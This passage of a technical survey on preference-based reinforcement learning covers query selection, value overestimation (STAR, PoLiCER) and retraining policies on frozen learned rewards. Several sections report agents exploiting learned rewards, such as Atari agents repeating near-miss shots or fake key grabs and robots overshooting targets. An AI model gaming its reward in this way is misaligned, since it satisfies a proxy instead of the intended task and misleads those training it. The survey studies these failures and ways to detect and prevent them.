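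Mixing familiar and unfamiliar clips lets the teacher compare short pushes with long ones, which helps correct the height of the learned reward as well as its slope. Familiar clips also keep the reward model accurate in the states the policy visits most often.

To mix queries this way, a program needs a measure of familiarity. *PrefO2O* (2026), a related method that transfers preferences learned from recorded data to online training, uses reconstruction error, which is the error a network makes when it compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. This error tends to be large for inputs unlike the training data.

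1. Compute the reconstruction error of every stored pair.
2. Count a pair as familiar or unfamiliar according to a threshold that changes during training.
3. Draw a batch with a set share of each kind. This share also changes during training, and an extra term favours variety among the unfamiliar pairs.

The computation needed for most of this grows only in proportion to the size of the buffer, and *PrefO2O* reports no measurable slowdown. But the policy may not be about to produce the clips that look unfamiliar. An odd movement from the exploration phase that nobody labelled could also have a high reconstruction error. PPE therefore generates new experience near the current policy as well as selecting from the buffer.

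Exploring ahead is harder for a real robot than for the block pusher, which can vary only one distance. Quadruped has 12 motor commands, and raising or lowering each slightly gives 4,096 combinations at a single moment. The humanoid's 21 commands give more than two million. A session of 100 queries can sample only a few of these, so most of the labels' value has to come from generalisation. On physical hardware, some unfamiliar actions could also damage the robot.

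Zhu and colleagues report that PPE used labels and the robot's experience more efficiently than its baselines across continuous control tasks. This supports the method as a whole, but the higher returns do not by themselves show that the reward model became harder to exploit, since extra exploration can speed up learning even when the reward is perfect.

### Should queries follow the policy or run ahead of it?

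The experiments on QPA and PPE concern different clips, so both results could hold even though they seem to support opposite advice about unfamiliar clips. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, queries from outside the recent trajectories mostly showed what the robot used to do. PPE selects behaviour that is unfamiliar to the reward model but still close to what the robot does now. Labelling behaviour just beyond the robot's current behaviour could therefore be a good use of the teacher's time, even if labelling abandoned behaviour is a poor one.

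The history of PPE supports the same conclusion. An earlier workshop version, *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), aligned its queries with the policy, much as QPA does. It found that a more accurate reward near the policy made training more reliable, and that encouraging diverse feedback considerably improved label efficiency. The 2025 version explicitly balanced familiar trajectories with unfamiliar ones.

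QPA also collects some feedback on behaviour the policy may adopt next, although it wasn't designed to. SAC keeps the policy's actions partly random, so recent trajectories include small departures from its usual behaviour. If the block pusher aims for 0.8 metres and its pushes scatter between 0.7 and 0.9, the teacher's answers cover distances up to 0.9. Hu and colleagues removed SAC's incentive for randomness and found that it had been important to QPA's performance. They treat exploring new states as separate from exploring in the choice of queries, but the two are connected in practice because QPA can only query new behaviour that the robot has recently tried.

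How far the queries should look beyond the policy's current behaviour therefore depends on how much the policy changes between labelling sessions. If the teacher answers often and the policy changes slowly, random variation in the current behaviour already includes much of what the robot will do next, and QPA's simple rule may be enough. Deliberate exploration is more valuable when sessions are far apart and the policy learns quickly. A direct test would give the same number of labels to recent clips, old clips and newly explored clips close to the policy's current behaviour, then measure the learned reward's error on the states visited after the next round of training. This error can be measured when the teacher is scripted.

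Both methods can still miss a large error in the learned reward if it lies far from the robot's current behaviour. If the policy changes gradually while queries continue, the teacher will usually see some sign of the error as the policy approaches it, but after the last query there are no new labels to correct it.

### Several policies, and clips that are easy to compare

QPA and PPE build their queries around a single policy. If that policy settles into mediocre behaviour, its recent clips all show that same behaviour. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026) avoid this in *PB²* by training a population of policies together. They found that existing methods could get stuck in mediocre behaviour and need excessive feedback.

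One policy in the population, the anchor, trains on the learned reward alone. The algorithm also computes a diversity bonus from a network called a discriminator, which guesses from a state $s$ which policy reached it. For policy $i$ the bonus in *PB²* is

$$r_{\text{disc}} = \log q(i \mid s) - \log p(i)$$

where $q(i \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to policy $i$, and $p(i)$ is that policy's share of the population. With four equally common policies, a state that could belong to any of them earns a bonus of 0, and a state that clearly belongs to policy $i$ earns about 1.4. The bonus therefore favours policies that go to different places.

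The queries come from the recent trajectories of every policy in the population, so they are both current and varied. In the block example, one policy might push the block half a metre, another a full metre and a third nearly two. The teacher could then reject a long push before the anchor policy had learned to make one. The clips are also easier to tell apart. Driss and colleagues found that existing methods performed substantially worse when the teacher made errors on similar trajectories, while their own method was considerably more robust. However, every policy needs its own experience, which is easy to collect in simulation but hard to collect on a single physical robot.

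SENIOR, the method that did best in the robot-arm comparison above, is also designed to make clips easier to judge. High disagreement alone can select a clip in which the robot barely moves, and a person may struggle to compare it with anything. Ni and colleagues therefore choose pairs in which the robot's gripper moves a lot and in different directions. They first estimate how tightly the gripper's positions cluster within each clip and keep the pairs with the widest spread. They then select the pairs whose clips differ most in their main direction of movement.

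SENIOR also pays the robot a bonus for visiting certain positions. The bonus is largest where the ratio

$$g = \frac{\text{density in the preference data}}{\text{density in the robot's experience}}$$

is highest, which means positions that are common in the teacher's preference data but that the robot seldom visits. It starts at no more than 0.1 per step and shrinks during training. PPE sends the robot toward places where labels are missing, whereas this bonus draws it back toward places the teacher has already judged. That should make exploitation less likely, because the reward model has labels there, but it does less to uncover errors elsewhere.

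SENIOR averaged 86% success, compared with 53% for PEBBLE, using a scripted teacher that never makes mistakes. There were no wrong answers for SENIOR's easier comparisons to prevent, so the gain must come from more informative clips, better exploration or both. The advantage could be larger with human teachers, who do make mistakes. But SENIOR prefers clips full of movement, so if a robot has learned to exploit the reward by standing still, SENIOR is unlikely to show the teacher those clips.

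## Inflated value estimates: STAR and PoLiCER

Better queries make the reward model more accurate, but in PEBBLE and the methods built on it, the policy learns from the reward only through the Q-function. Training shifts the policy toward the actions the Q-function rates highest, and the Q-function has errors beyond those in the reward model. STAR and PoLiCER are designed to keep those errors from growing when the reward model is trained on few labels.

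### How a small error grows

Suppose a robot walks steadily and earns a reward of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. The robot has never tried shuffling, which actually earns 0.4 per step, but the Q-network estimates its value at 55. The policy therefore switches to shuffling. If the estimate had been 45, the policy would have kept walking, so an error in this estimate changes the robot's behaviour only when it raises the value of shuffling above that of walking.

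The Bellman equation also spreads the overestimate to earlier steps. An overestimate of 5 in one state raises the estimate for the step before it by 4.95, and the estimate a hundred steps earlier by about 1.8.

If the reward is correct, practice fixes the problem. The robot shuffles, collects rewards of 0.4 per step, and the estimated value of shuffling drops below 50. But if the reward model gives shuffling 0.52 per step, the estimate settles at 52. Shuffling still looks better than walking, so the robot keeps doing it, even though its true value is 40. A reward error of 0.12 per step has become a value error of 12. More practice will not correct this error, but a label that ranks shuffling below walking could.

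*Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes two sources of error in value estimates. The replay buffer covers a tiny part of the possible states and actions, so the Q-network extrapolates to the rest, and an inaccurate reward model makes the resulting overestimates worse. The paper's method, SEER, softens the teacher's labels and constrains the policy with a second, more conservative Q-function. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same researchers, keeps this design and adds an analysis of the reward model. Both papers use the same online robot tasks, label budgets and competing methods, so STAR's results do not independently confirm SEER's.

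### Capping the reward gap

Take one labelled pair, and let $\Delta$ be the total learned reward of the preferred segment minus that of the other. The Bradley–Terry probability of the teacher's answer is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, and the standard loss and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p, \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\Delta} = p - 1$$

Since $p$ is always below 1, the slope is always negative, and widening the gap always lowers the loss, though by less as the gap grows. The slope is −0.1 at a gap of 2.2 and −0.01 at 4.6.

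The gap stays finite because STAR, like PEBBLE, limits each step's reward to between −1 and 1, so the total rewards of two 50-step segments can differ by at most 100. But a network trained on only 100 labels can keep lowering its loss by predicting those labels with more confidence, and Bai and colleagues argue that this overconfidence makes it generalise badly. They use "reward over-optimization" to mean this overfitting of the reward model, which happens before the policy exploits the model.

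Their remedy is label smoothing, a technique from image classification. It moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of each label onto the rejected segment:

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon = -(1-\varepsilon)\log p - \varepsilon \log(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon}{d\Delta} = p - (1-\varepsilon)$$

The slope is now zero when $p = 1-\varepsilon$. Solving $1/(1+e^{-\Delta}) = 1-\varepsilon$ for the gap gives

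$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

Training widens a gap smaller than $\Delta^*$ and narrows a larger one. The target $\Delta^*$ is 4.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 2.9 for STAR's default of 0.05, and 2.2 for 0.1. Spread over 50 steps, a gap of 2.9 is only 0.06 per step.

Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which, like smoothing, keeps the predicted probabilities between 5% and 95%. Under their assumption, however, a wider gap still makes the observed answer more likely, so no finite gap minimizes the loss. The assumption limits the damage from a wrong label but, unlike smoothing, doesn't restrain the model when every label is right.

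The cap is exact only for a pair considered alone. Suppose the teacher prefers clip A to B, B to C, and A to C. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so the three cannot all equal 2.9. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the best compromise is about 2.3 for each neighbouring pair and 4.6 for A and C.

### What smoothing leaves unchanged

In the block-pushing example, suppose the learned reward is $r(x) = wx$ and the only label is a preference for a 0.8-metre push over a 0.2-metre one. The standard loss raises $w$ without limit. Smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ stops $w$ at about 4.9, where $0.6w \approx 2.9$. In both cases the longest push gets the highest reward, so the robot pushes the block two metres. Smoothing makes the reward model less confident but does not add a comparison with pushes longer than 0.8 metres.

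Rescaling a reward does not change which policy is best, so the gain must come from something other than the overall size of the rewards. Smoothing may keep a flexible network from overfitting to its few labelled clips. Bai and colleagues plotted learned and true rewards over time for Cheetah-run and a window-opening task. The learned reward followed the true one closely with smoothing, but fluctuated more and strayed further without it. The plotted clips came from a trained policy, which makes the comparison more relevant to exploitation than a test on random behaviour, but it covers only two tasks and gives no error figures.

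Even an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 improved performance, but very large values made it worse. The best amount of smoothing was higher for tasks with few labels than for those with 1,000 or 4,000. More labels therefore seem to reduce the same overfitting that smoothing does.

*RIME* (2024), a study of unreliable teachers, found almost no benefit from label smoothing when 30% of the labels were wrong. Like STAR, it put 95% of each label on the preferred segment. Adding smoothing to PEBBLE changed the return on Walker from 431 to 425 and on Quadruped from 125 to 117, while success at hammering a nail fell from 8.6% to 4.2%. These results are compatible with STAR's, because the runs used between 1,000 and 80,000 labels, far more than most of STAR's, and random mistakes already limit the reward gap. If a teacher prefers the better of two clips 70% of the time, the reward gap that minimizes the standard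 loss is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, and smoothing lowers it only to 0.75.

### A second, more cautious Q-function

Even with a perfect reward model, a Q-function can overestimate the value of actions the robot has never tried. STAR therefore trains a second Q-function that bootstraps only from stored actions, so it estimates the next state's value using only actions the robot has already taken.

When there are only a few possible actions, the cautious version of Q-learning uses the highest value among the actions stored for the next state. If those actions have values of 10, 12 and 14, and the network gives an untried action a value of 20, the cautious version uses 14, while ordinary Q-learning uses 20. Bai and colleagues apply the cautious version to box-pushing puzzles and simulated construction tasks, keeping the replay buffer as a graph of states joined by actions.

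Robot joints have a continuous range of commands, so for the robot tasks they replace the maximum with a soft version:

$$V_\beta(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\left[\exp\big(Q_\xi(s,a)/\beta\big)\right]$$

Here $Q_\xi$ is the cautious Q-function and $D$ is the replay buffer. A very small $\beta$ gives the highest stored value and a very large one gives the average. With STAR's setting of 6, the values 10, 12 and 14 produce 12.2, close to their average of 12. (The published formula has $1/\beta$ outside the exponential, but only the form above has the limits that Bai and colleagues describe.)

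They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the maximum-based version converges to values no higher than the ordinary optimal ones, and equal to them if the robot has tried every action in every state. The proof does not cover the soft version used on robots. A robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so each state usually has only one stored action, and the network has to generalise from similar states.

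The guarantee is also limited to values under the learned reward. Once the block-pushing robot has made a two-metre push, that push is in the buffer with its inflated reward, so the second, cautious Q-function overestimates its value too. This Q-function protects against overestimating actions the robot has not taken, which does not stop a policy from exploiting the reward model through the actions it takes.

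### A penalty for straying

STAR turns the cautious values into a reference policy $\hat\pi$, which chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q_\xi(s,a))$. It then penalises the robot's policy for differing from this reference. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. The policy is trained to maximise

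$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q_\theta(s,a) - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)\,\right]$$

where $Q_\theta$ is the ordinary Q-function and $\eta$ is 0.1. The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward straying and is presumably a misprint.

Substituting the definition of $\hat\pi$ shows how much influence the penalty has. For a policy that keeps its actions partly random,

$$-\eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q_\xi(s,a)\right] + \eta\, \mathcal{H}(\pi) - \eta \log Z(s)$$

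where $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the randomness of the policy's actions and $Z(s)$ is a constant that the policy cannot affect. So the policy maximises the ordinary Q-value plus a tenth of the cautious one, with a small bonus for randomness. If $Q_\theta$ rates an untried action 6 points above the best stored one, $Q_\xi$ has to rate it 60 points below to cancel the advantage. The penalty mainly decides between actions whose ordinary values are close. That may be enough to matter, since small changes in a joint command often have nearly equal values.

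The protection has another gap when actions are continuous. Training $Q_\xi$ uses only actions that have been tried, but computing the penalty may require its value for an untried action chosen by the policy. The network then extrapolates, and nothing forces the estimate to be low.

Keeping the policy close to past actions could also slow the discovery of better behaviour for the teacher to judge, as a penalty on disagreement can. STAR still learned faster than its competitors from few labels, so the benefit outweighed any such slowdown on these tasks.

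### Results with few labels

Bai and colleagues compared STAR with PEBBLE, SURF and MRN on three locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks. MRN (Meta-Reward-Net) is a 2022 method from a team that included two of the STAR researchers. It trains the Q-function on the learned reward, then adjusts the reward model so that the resulting Q-values agree better with the teacher's labels. An error-free scripted teacher answered between 100 and 4,000 queries per task. All four methods chose their queries by disagreement, and each ran five times.

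The table gives average scores as a fraction of what SAC achieved with the true reward.

| Tasks | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Robot arm | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

STAR's lead is widest on the robot arm. A score of 1.00 means that it matched SAC on average, not that it always succeeded. In the ablation, it opened the window in 65% of trials and swept the object into the hole in 81%.

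The ablation removed each part in turn. Cheetah-run figures are true returns, and the others are success rates in per cent.

| Task | Neither | Label smoothing only | Cautious Q-function only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 491.5 | 579.7 | 609.2 | 713.5 |
| Window open | 10.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Sweep into | 41.6 | 51.4 | 59.7 | 81.2 |

Each part helped on every task, and the cautious Q-function helped more. On Cheetah-run, the Q-function alone added 118 points and smoothing alone added 88, for a sum close to the 222 points gained by using both. The table has no standard deviations, which matters on the arm tasks because success rates in such experiments often vary widely between runs. Still, the ordering is the same on all three tasks, which is fair evidence that the two parts address different problems.

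All the measured online results come from a teacher that never errs, and MRN's record suggests they may not hold when the teacher makes mistakes. The next table uses figures from *RIME*. Its wrong-label columns average over five error rates of up to 30%.

| Task | PEBBLE, no errors | MRN, no errors | PEBBLE, wrong labels | MRN, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk (return) | 877 | 914 | 692 | 537 |
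| Quadruped-walk (return) | 620 | 683 | 209 | 140 |
| Hammer (success) | 37% | 67% | 26% | 6% |

MRN beat PEBBLE when the labels were right and lost to it when some were wrong. SURF and RUNE also fell behind PEBBLE when some labels were wrong, though the runs varied a lot, so each individual difference is uncertain. According to *RIME*, this happens because methods that get more from each label depend more on its quality. STAR is designed to get a lot from 100 labels, so it could have the same weakness.

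Bai and colleagues tested STAR with human labels on fixed datasets, where it scored slightly higher than its closest competitor in locomotion (91.5 against 88.7) and slightly lower than the best one in manipulation (77.0 against 79.3). In online training, they taught simulated robots to march, prowl, jump high and do a backflip, using 50 human queries for each skill. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 queries for their backflip. Bai and colleagues demonstrated their skills on video, with no scores to compare.

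### What the overestimation figures measure

Bai and colleagues tested whether STAR's values were more accurate. During training on Cheetah-run, they averaged the Q-function's estimates over 10,000 states and compared this average with the discounted true return that the current policy earned. SURF's values were 32% too high, MRN's 25% and STAR's 7%. Bai and colleagues give no figure for PEBBLE.

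The comparison is valid only if the learned and true rewards are on the same scale, which preference labels do not ensure. Suppose a cheetah earns a true reward of 0.7 per step, for a discounted return of 70. A reward model that equals the true reward plus 0.2 trains the same policy in episodes of fixed length. However, even an exact Q-function for that model would give 90 and appear to overestimate by 29%. A reward model that equals twice the true reward minus 1 also ranks everything correctly, but its exact Q-function would appear to underestimate by 43%. Label smoothing deliberately changes the size of the learned rewards, so part of STAR's lower figure could come from the change of scale. Bai and colleagues normalised the learned reward for their plots of reward quality but do not describe doing so for the value test.

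Even on a common scale, the figure combines two errors. In the notation of the QPA bound,

$$\hat Q - Q^\pi_r = \underbrace{(\hat Q - Q^\pi_{\hat r})}_{\text{value error}} + \underbrace{(Q^\pi_{\hat r} - Q^\pi_r)}_{\text{reward error}}$$

The first part is the Q-function's error relative to the learned reward, and the second is the learned reward's error relative to the task. These errors can offset each other. If the values are 20 points too high for a reward model that is itself 15 points too low, the measured error is only 5 points. Adding up the reward model's discounted outputs while the policy runs would separate the two. Repeating that for the four versions in the ablation would show whether smoothing reduces the reward error and the conservative Q-function reduces the value error, as intended.

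An average over states also doesn't show whether the Q-function ranks actions correctly. Overrating every action by 10 leaves the policy unchanged, but overrating only one bad action by 10 may completely change the robot's behaviour, even though it barely affects the average.

Measurements on physical robots show why a lower value estimate is not necessarily more accurate. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) introduces PACT, which lowers the values of poor behaviour leading up to a human takeover. The paper compares learned values with the return the robot later received on five tasks.

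| Task | HIL-SERL (baseline) | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Press | +0.029 | −0.042 |
| Insertion | +0.114 | −0.061 |
| Pick | +0.019 | −0.107 |
| Pick and place | +0.054 | −0.146 |
| Assembly | +0.060 | −0.152 |

PACT replaced overestimates with underestimates, and on four of the five tasks the underestimates were larger than the overestimates had been. This may still be an improvement. The episodes succeeded after a person intervened, so the return following a bad movement includes the benefit of the intervention. A value below that return could be closer to what the robot would have achieved alone.

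Bai and colleagues cite QPA but don't compare STAR with it. The two methods change different parts of PEBBLE, so a robot could use QPA's queries with STAR's Q-functions. Testing that combination would show whether better-chosen queries make the conservative Q-function unnecessary.

### PoLiCER: resetting what early labels taught

Like QPA, PoLiCER (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) queries the teacher about clips the current policy is likely to produce. But Heo, Kim and colleagues argue that such queries can cause overestimation if nothing else in the method changes, because each session covers a narrow range of behaviour and the reward model overfits the feedback it received early on.

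In the block example, the first sessions cover only short pushes, and the reward model trains on them repeatedly. By the time the robot pushes a metre, the model may favour longer pushes so strongly that a few contrary labels change it too slowly. The Q-function has also learned from this faulty reward, and its high values keep the robot pushing too far.

PoLiCER responds by resetting a reward model along with its associated Q-function, replacing their learned weights with fresh ones and training them again. The stored experience and the teacher's answers can be kept, so this takes much less work than starting the robot over. The new reward model can learn from early and late labels together instead of having to undo what it learned from the early ones. Resetting the Q-function too makes sense because the old one would still favor the actions it had overrated until further training corrected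 it.

Heo and colleagues make the resets selective, basing them on the output of the critic, or Q-function. This output is available during training even when the true reward is unknown, but it rises both when a policy improves and when it exploits an error. Comparing several critics could help. If one estimates 80 where two others estimate 50, it is a natural candidate for a reset. But if all three share the error, comparing them won't reveal it. Choosing queries by disagreement has the same limitation.

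A reset can help when a network has failed to learn from its labels, but not when the labels it needs were never collected. A new reward model trained only on pushes of up to 0.8 metres may again predict higher rewards for longer pushes and lead the robot to push to two metres. Resets therefore have to be combined with continued queries, which PoLiCER also makes. A new network is also unreliable until it has trained, so a policy trained on its rewards too soon could lose good behaviour.

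Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing preference-based methods on locomotion and robot-arm tasks. The higher returns fit their explanation, but better queries could also have produced them. Recording the value error just before and after each reset, with the queries held fixed, would test the explanation directly.

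## Training a new policy on the finished reward

PoLiCER resets a reward model and its Q-function while the teacher is still answering queries. A harder test resets the policy instead and gives it no further help from the teacher:

1. Train a policy and a reward model together in the usual way.
2. Freeze the reward model.
3. Start a new policy from random weights and train it on the frozen reward.
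4. Compare the new policy's true return with the first policy's.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that new policies trained on the finished reward frequently earned low true returns, even when the first policy had done well. If the reward model has captured the task, a new policy should do about as well as the first, and it may learn faster because its reward never changes.

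### What the first policy's success can hide

The first policy learns the task from a series of reward models, each of which only has to be accurate for the behaviour the policy can produce at that stage. By the end of training, the policy performs well, so the finished reward's errors on clumsy behaviour no longer affect it. A new policy trained on the finished reward encounters those errors immediately because it starts out clumsy.

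Suppose that after many queries the block-pushing robot's learned reward correctly peaks at one metre. But it wrongly gives 0.6 for leaving the block alone and only 0.4 for a push of 0.3 metres, when the true rewards are 0 and 0.3. The first policy pushes the block one metre, and it stays there because any small change lowers its reward. A new policy starts with pushes of about 0.1 metres, where shorter pushes score better. If training changes the distance gradually, the robot ends up not pushing the block.

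In this case the new policy is stuck at a learned reward of 0.6, although a proper one-metre push would earn 1.0. A better training algorithm might find that push and solve the problem. If the learned reward instead gave 1.5 for a two-metre push, a better algorithm would make things worse, because it would be more likely to find the two-metre push. If the new policy's learned return is below the first policy's, this suggests that the new policy is stuck. A higher return suggests that it has found a false high reward.

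### HalfCheetah: a better first policy and a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues ran their main test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The true reward is a simple formula that favours forward speed and penalises large motor commands. Their training method was close to PEBBLE's but left out the initial exploration phase. The method used a single reward model and chose queries at random. A scripted teacher, which made random errors at the rate the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step segments over 50 rounds.

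McKinney and colleagues varied the first policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. The policy therefore trained for about 20,000 steps between query sessions in the shortest runs and 160,000 in the longest. They did ten runs for each training length, then trained five new policies on the frozen reward from each run.

With more training, the first policy's true return rose, but the true return of the new policies fell. Someone who judged the reward models by the first policy's performance, as most researchers do, would have chosen the worst ones for retraining. The new policies used the same algorithm and settings at every budget, so a general weakness in SAC cannot explain the trend. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the results appear as learning curves, without a table of final returns. The 50 retrainings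 at each budget also share ten reward models, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent runs would.

#### Were there too many good clips?

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the labels in the long training runs were concentrated on high-reward behaviour. For example, if the cheetah needs 500,000 steps to learn to run well, the shortest training runs have about 25 query sessions before that point, and half of their labels describe clumsy movement. The longest have only about three, so 94% of their labels compare examples of good running. The reward model may then overfit to good running and guide a new policy poorly.

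They plotted the true rewards of the queried segments for one run at each extreme. The segments from the 8-million-step run clustered at high rewards, while those from the 1-million-step run were spread more evenly. This fits their explanation, which they present as a hypothesis and did not test separately. Longer training also gives the policy more time to adapt to each version of the reward model, which could affect the labels in other ways. A direct test would be to replace some of the labels from a long run with comparisons of clumsy movement, refit the reward model and train new policies on it.

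The HalfCheetah plots show only the new policies' true returns, so it is unclear whether these policies got stuck, as the hypothesis implies, or found behavior that the learned reward wrongly scores highly.

*Position* (2026) argues more broadly that reward models for robots need data on bad behaviour. Collecting that data could conflict with training the first policy efficiently. QPA's focus on recent behaviour helps the policy in training, but it should increase the crowding as that policy improves. Labels on clumsy behaviour may no longer help a policy that has moved past it, but they may be the ones needed to train the next policy.

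### Two rooms and five reward models

A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows how falsely high rewards can mislead a new policy, and how averaging several reward models can prevent this. A wall with a two-cell gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside room and an outside room. The agent earns reward for staying inside, with true rewards ranging from −1 to 10 per cell.

The first policy learned by trial and error from 2,500 comparisons. McKinney and colleagues instead computed the new policy directly, making it nearly optimal for the frozen reward. Such a policy cannot get stuck on the way to a high reward, so it goes to any cell with a false reward high enough to justify the move.

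In 20 runs with a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. With the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the first policy from the same run. Averaging made almost no difference to the first policies' returns, so those returns did not reveal the problem with using a single model.

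The first policies mostly stayed inside, so few labels covered the outside room. The reward models sometimes gave cells in that room a higher reward than any cell inside, and the new policies went to those cells. Each of the five reward models was trained on its own resampled set of labels, and its output was normalised before averaging.

Averaging improves the result by lowering the highest mistaken reward. Suppose 100 outside cells have no labels, and a model's rewards for them scatter randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 will be about 2.5 on average. If the five models' errors are independent, averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the highest reward to about 1.1. If the learned reward for the inside room is 2, a new policy trained on a single model would usually go outside, while one trained on the average would usually stay inside.

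Averaging was particularly suitable for this grid because different models tended to make different errors in cells that no label covered. The reward network received each cell as a separate input, with no information about which cells were neighbours, so the weights for an unlabelled cell kept their random starting values. A robot's reward network receives positions and velocities, and several models may extrapolate from them in the same wrong direction, which averaging cannot correct.

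Ensembles of reward models are also common in language-model training, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes them as a practical way to reduce overoptimization. But McKinney and colleagues used only one reward model on HalfCheetah, so their results do not show whether averaging several would have helped a robot. They warn that remedies found in small experiments may not work on larger problems.

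#### No budget effect on a grid

McKinney and colleagues also varied the training budget on a separate 10-by-10 grid, where the agent had to reach one corner. The effect seen on HalfCheetah did not appear. The first and new policies both improved with more training and then levelled off, with the new ones doing slightly better.

The learned reward did get worse by one measure, its EPIC distance from the true reward, which began to grow after 400,000 steps. The new policies evidently did not depend on whatever had changed. McKinney and colleagues suggest that on such a small grid, the first policy either finds the best behaviour for its reward or explores too little to learn anything, which leaves little room for gradual decline. The evidence that longer training makes a reward less reusable therefore comes from one simulated robot with a simple true reward.

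### Near misses in Atari games

Five years earlier, Ibarz and colleagues ran the same test on nine Atari games. Their first agents trained for 50 million steps, with up to 6,800 labels spread over training. For each game, they froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it.

The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with continuing labels in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the training curves for these three games, the learned return climbs while the game score collapses, so the agent overoptimized the learned reward. Each curve comes from a single run, but the failures are large and result from specific behaviour.

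*Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of cases in which AI systems satisfied an objective without achieving its purpose, describes the three exploits:

| Game | What the reward model wrongly rewarded |
|---|---|
| Hero | Shots that seem about to hit a spider but barely miss |
| Montezuma's Revenge | A movement that seems to lead to grabbing a key but doesn't |
| Private Eye | Actions that seem to lead to catching a suspect but don't |

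In all three games, the agent earned reward for a step that normally comes just before success. Ibarz and colleagues link the exploits to imprecisely timed rewards. A comparison between clips depends on each clip's total reward, so it does not show which moment earned the reward. If the agent always grabs the key after approaching it in the labelled clips, a reward model can fit the labels by rewarding the approach. This is harmless as long as the agent completes the grab, but a new agent can learn to repeat the approach without ever taking the key. A teacher who saw a few of these near misses could rank them below a real grab.

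Before the new agents exploited the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues had run a reasonable check on them. They plotted learned against true reward on the behaviour of successful agents and found that, with scripted labels, the two generally agreed, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. Lee and colleagues offered similar plots as evidence that PEBBLE's rewards were accurate. The Atari results show that a learned reward can closely match the true one on a trained policy's behaviour and still be easy for another policy to exploit.

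The same experiments are also some of the best evidence for continued querying. While labels kept arriving, the agents' scores sometimes dropped as the learned return rose, particularly when the labels contained errors, but only temporarily. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward was frozen. They attribute this to the teacher's ability to mark down an exploit once it becomes common in the agent's behaviour. The finished reward model can still contain errors that the first agent did not exploit, and if a new agent exploits them, there is no teacher to correct them.

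### Retraining tests since 2025

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use preferences to learn a correction to a flawed hand-written reward. The results of McKinney and colleagues led them to test this method in the same way, by training new policies on the corrected reward. In simulations of traffic control, blood glucose management and pandemic policy, these policies performed almost optimally, averaged over three runs.

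Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies for longer than the policies used during the correction. Performance improved further on the pandemic task, but on the glucose task it deteriorated after many more steps. They therefore recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as those used during the correction. This makes sense when repeating the same procedure, but a policy trained with a faster algorithm could start exploiting the reward's errors within that number of steps.

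These rewards may have still worked for training a new policy because the hand-written part gave useful guidance early in training, which a reward learned entirely from preferences might lack. None of the tasks involved a robot, so the results do not contradict those on HalfCheetah.

*MAPL* (2026) is more encouraging for robots, showing that a learned reward can train several policies from scratch. It fits a reward model for legged locomotion to 500 pairs of trajectories, then uses the reward to train five policies from different random starting weights. On every terrain, these policies performed at least as well as policies trained on a carefully tuned expert reward, and on some they performed better. However, performance was measured by how closely the robot followed a commanded speed, so a policy could score well and still exploit errors in other parts of the reward. The comparison also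 doesn't vary how long an earlier policy trained, which was the factor that mattered on HalfCheetah.

### When a reward for one policy is enough

Someone who needs only one working robot can keep the first policy and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this if the robot stays in its training environment and only has to work passably well. But they argue that such a method learns a policy from preferences, with the reward as a training aid, and should not be described as learning a reward function. Training also has to stop when the queries stop, or at least someone has to keep checking the policy's behaviour, since further training could take the policy to states where the frozen reward is wrong.

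Even restarting on the same robot, the mildest form of reuse, can fail, as it did on HalfCheetah. Researchers may need to restart to use a larger policy network or because a run has gone wrong. They can keep all the old labels and resume querying, so that the teacher sees the new policy's early mistakes. *FLoRA* (2025) also notes that the choice of queries can leave a reward unable to train new agents. Its method keeps the original reward model and fits only a few additional weights to new preferences, which reduces the risk that new labels will erase what the model already learned.

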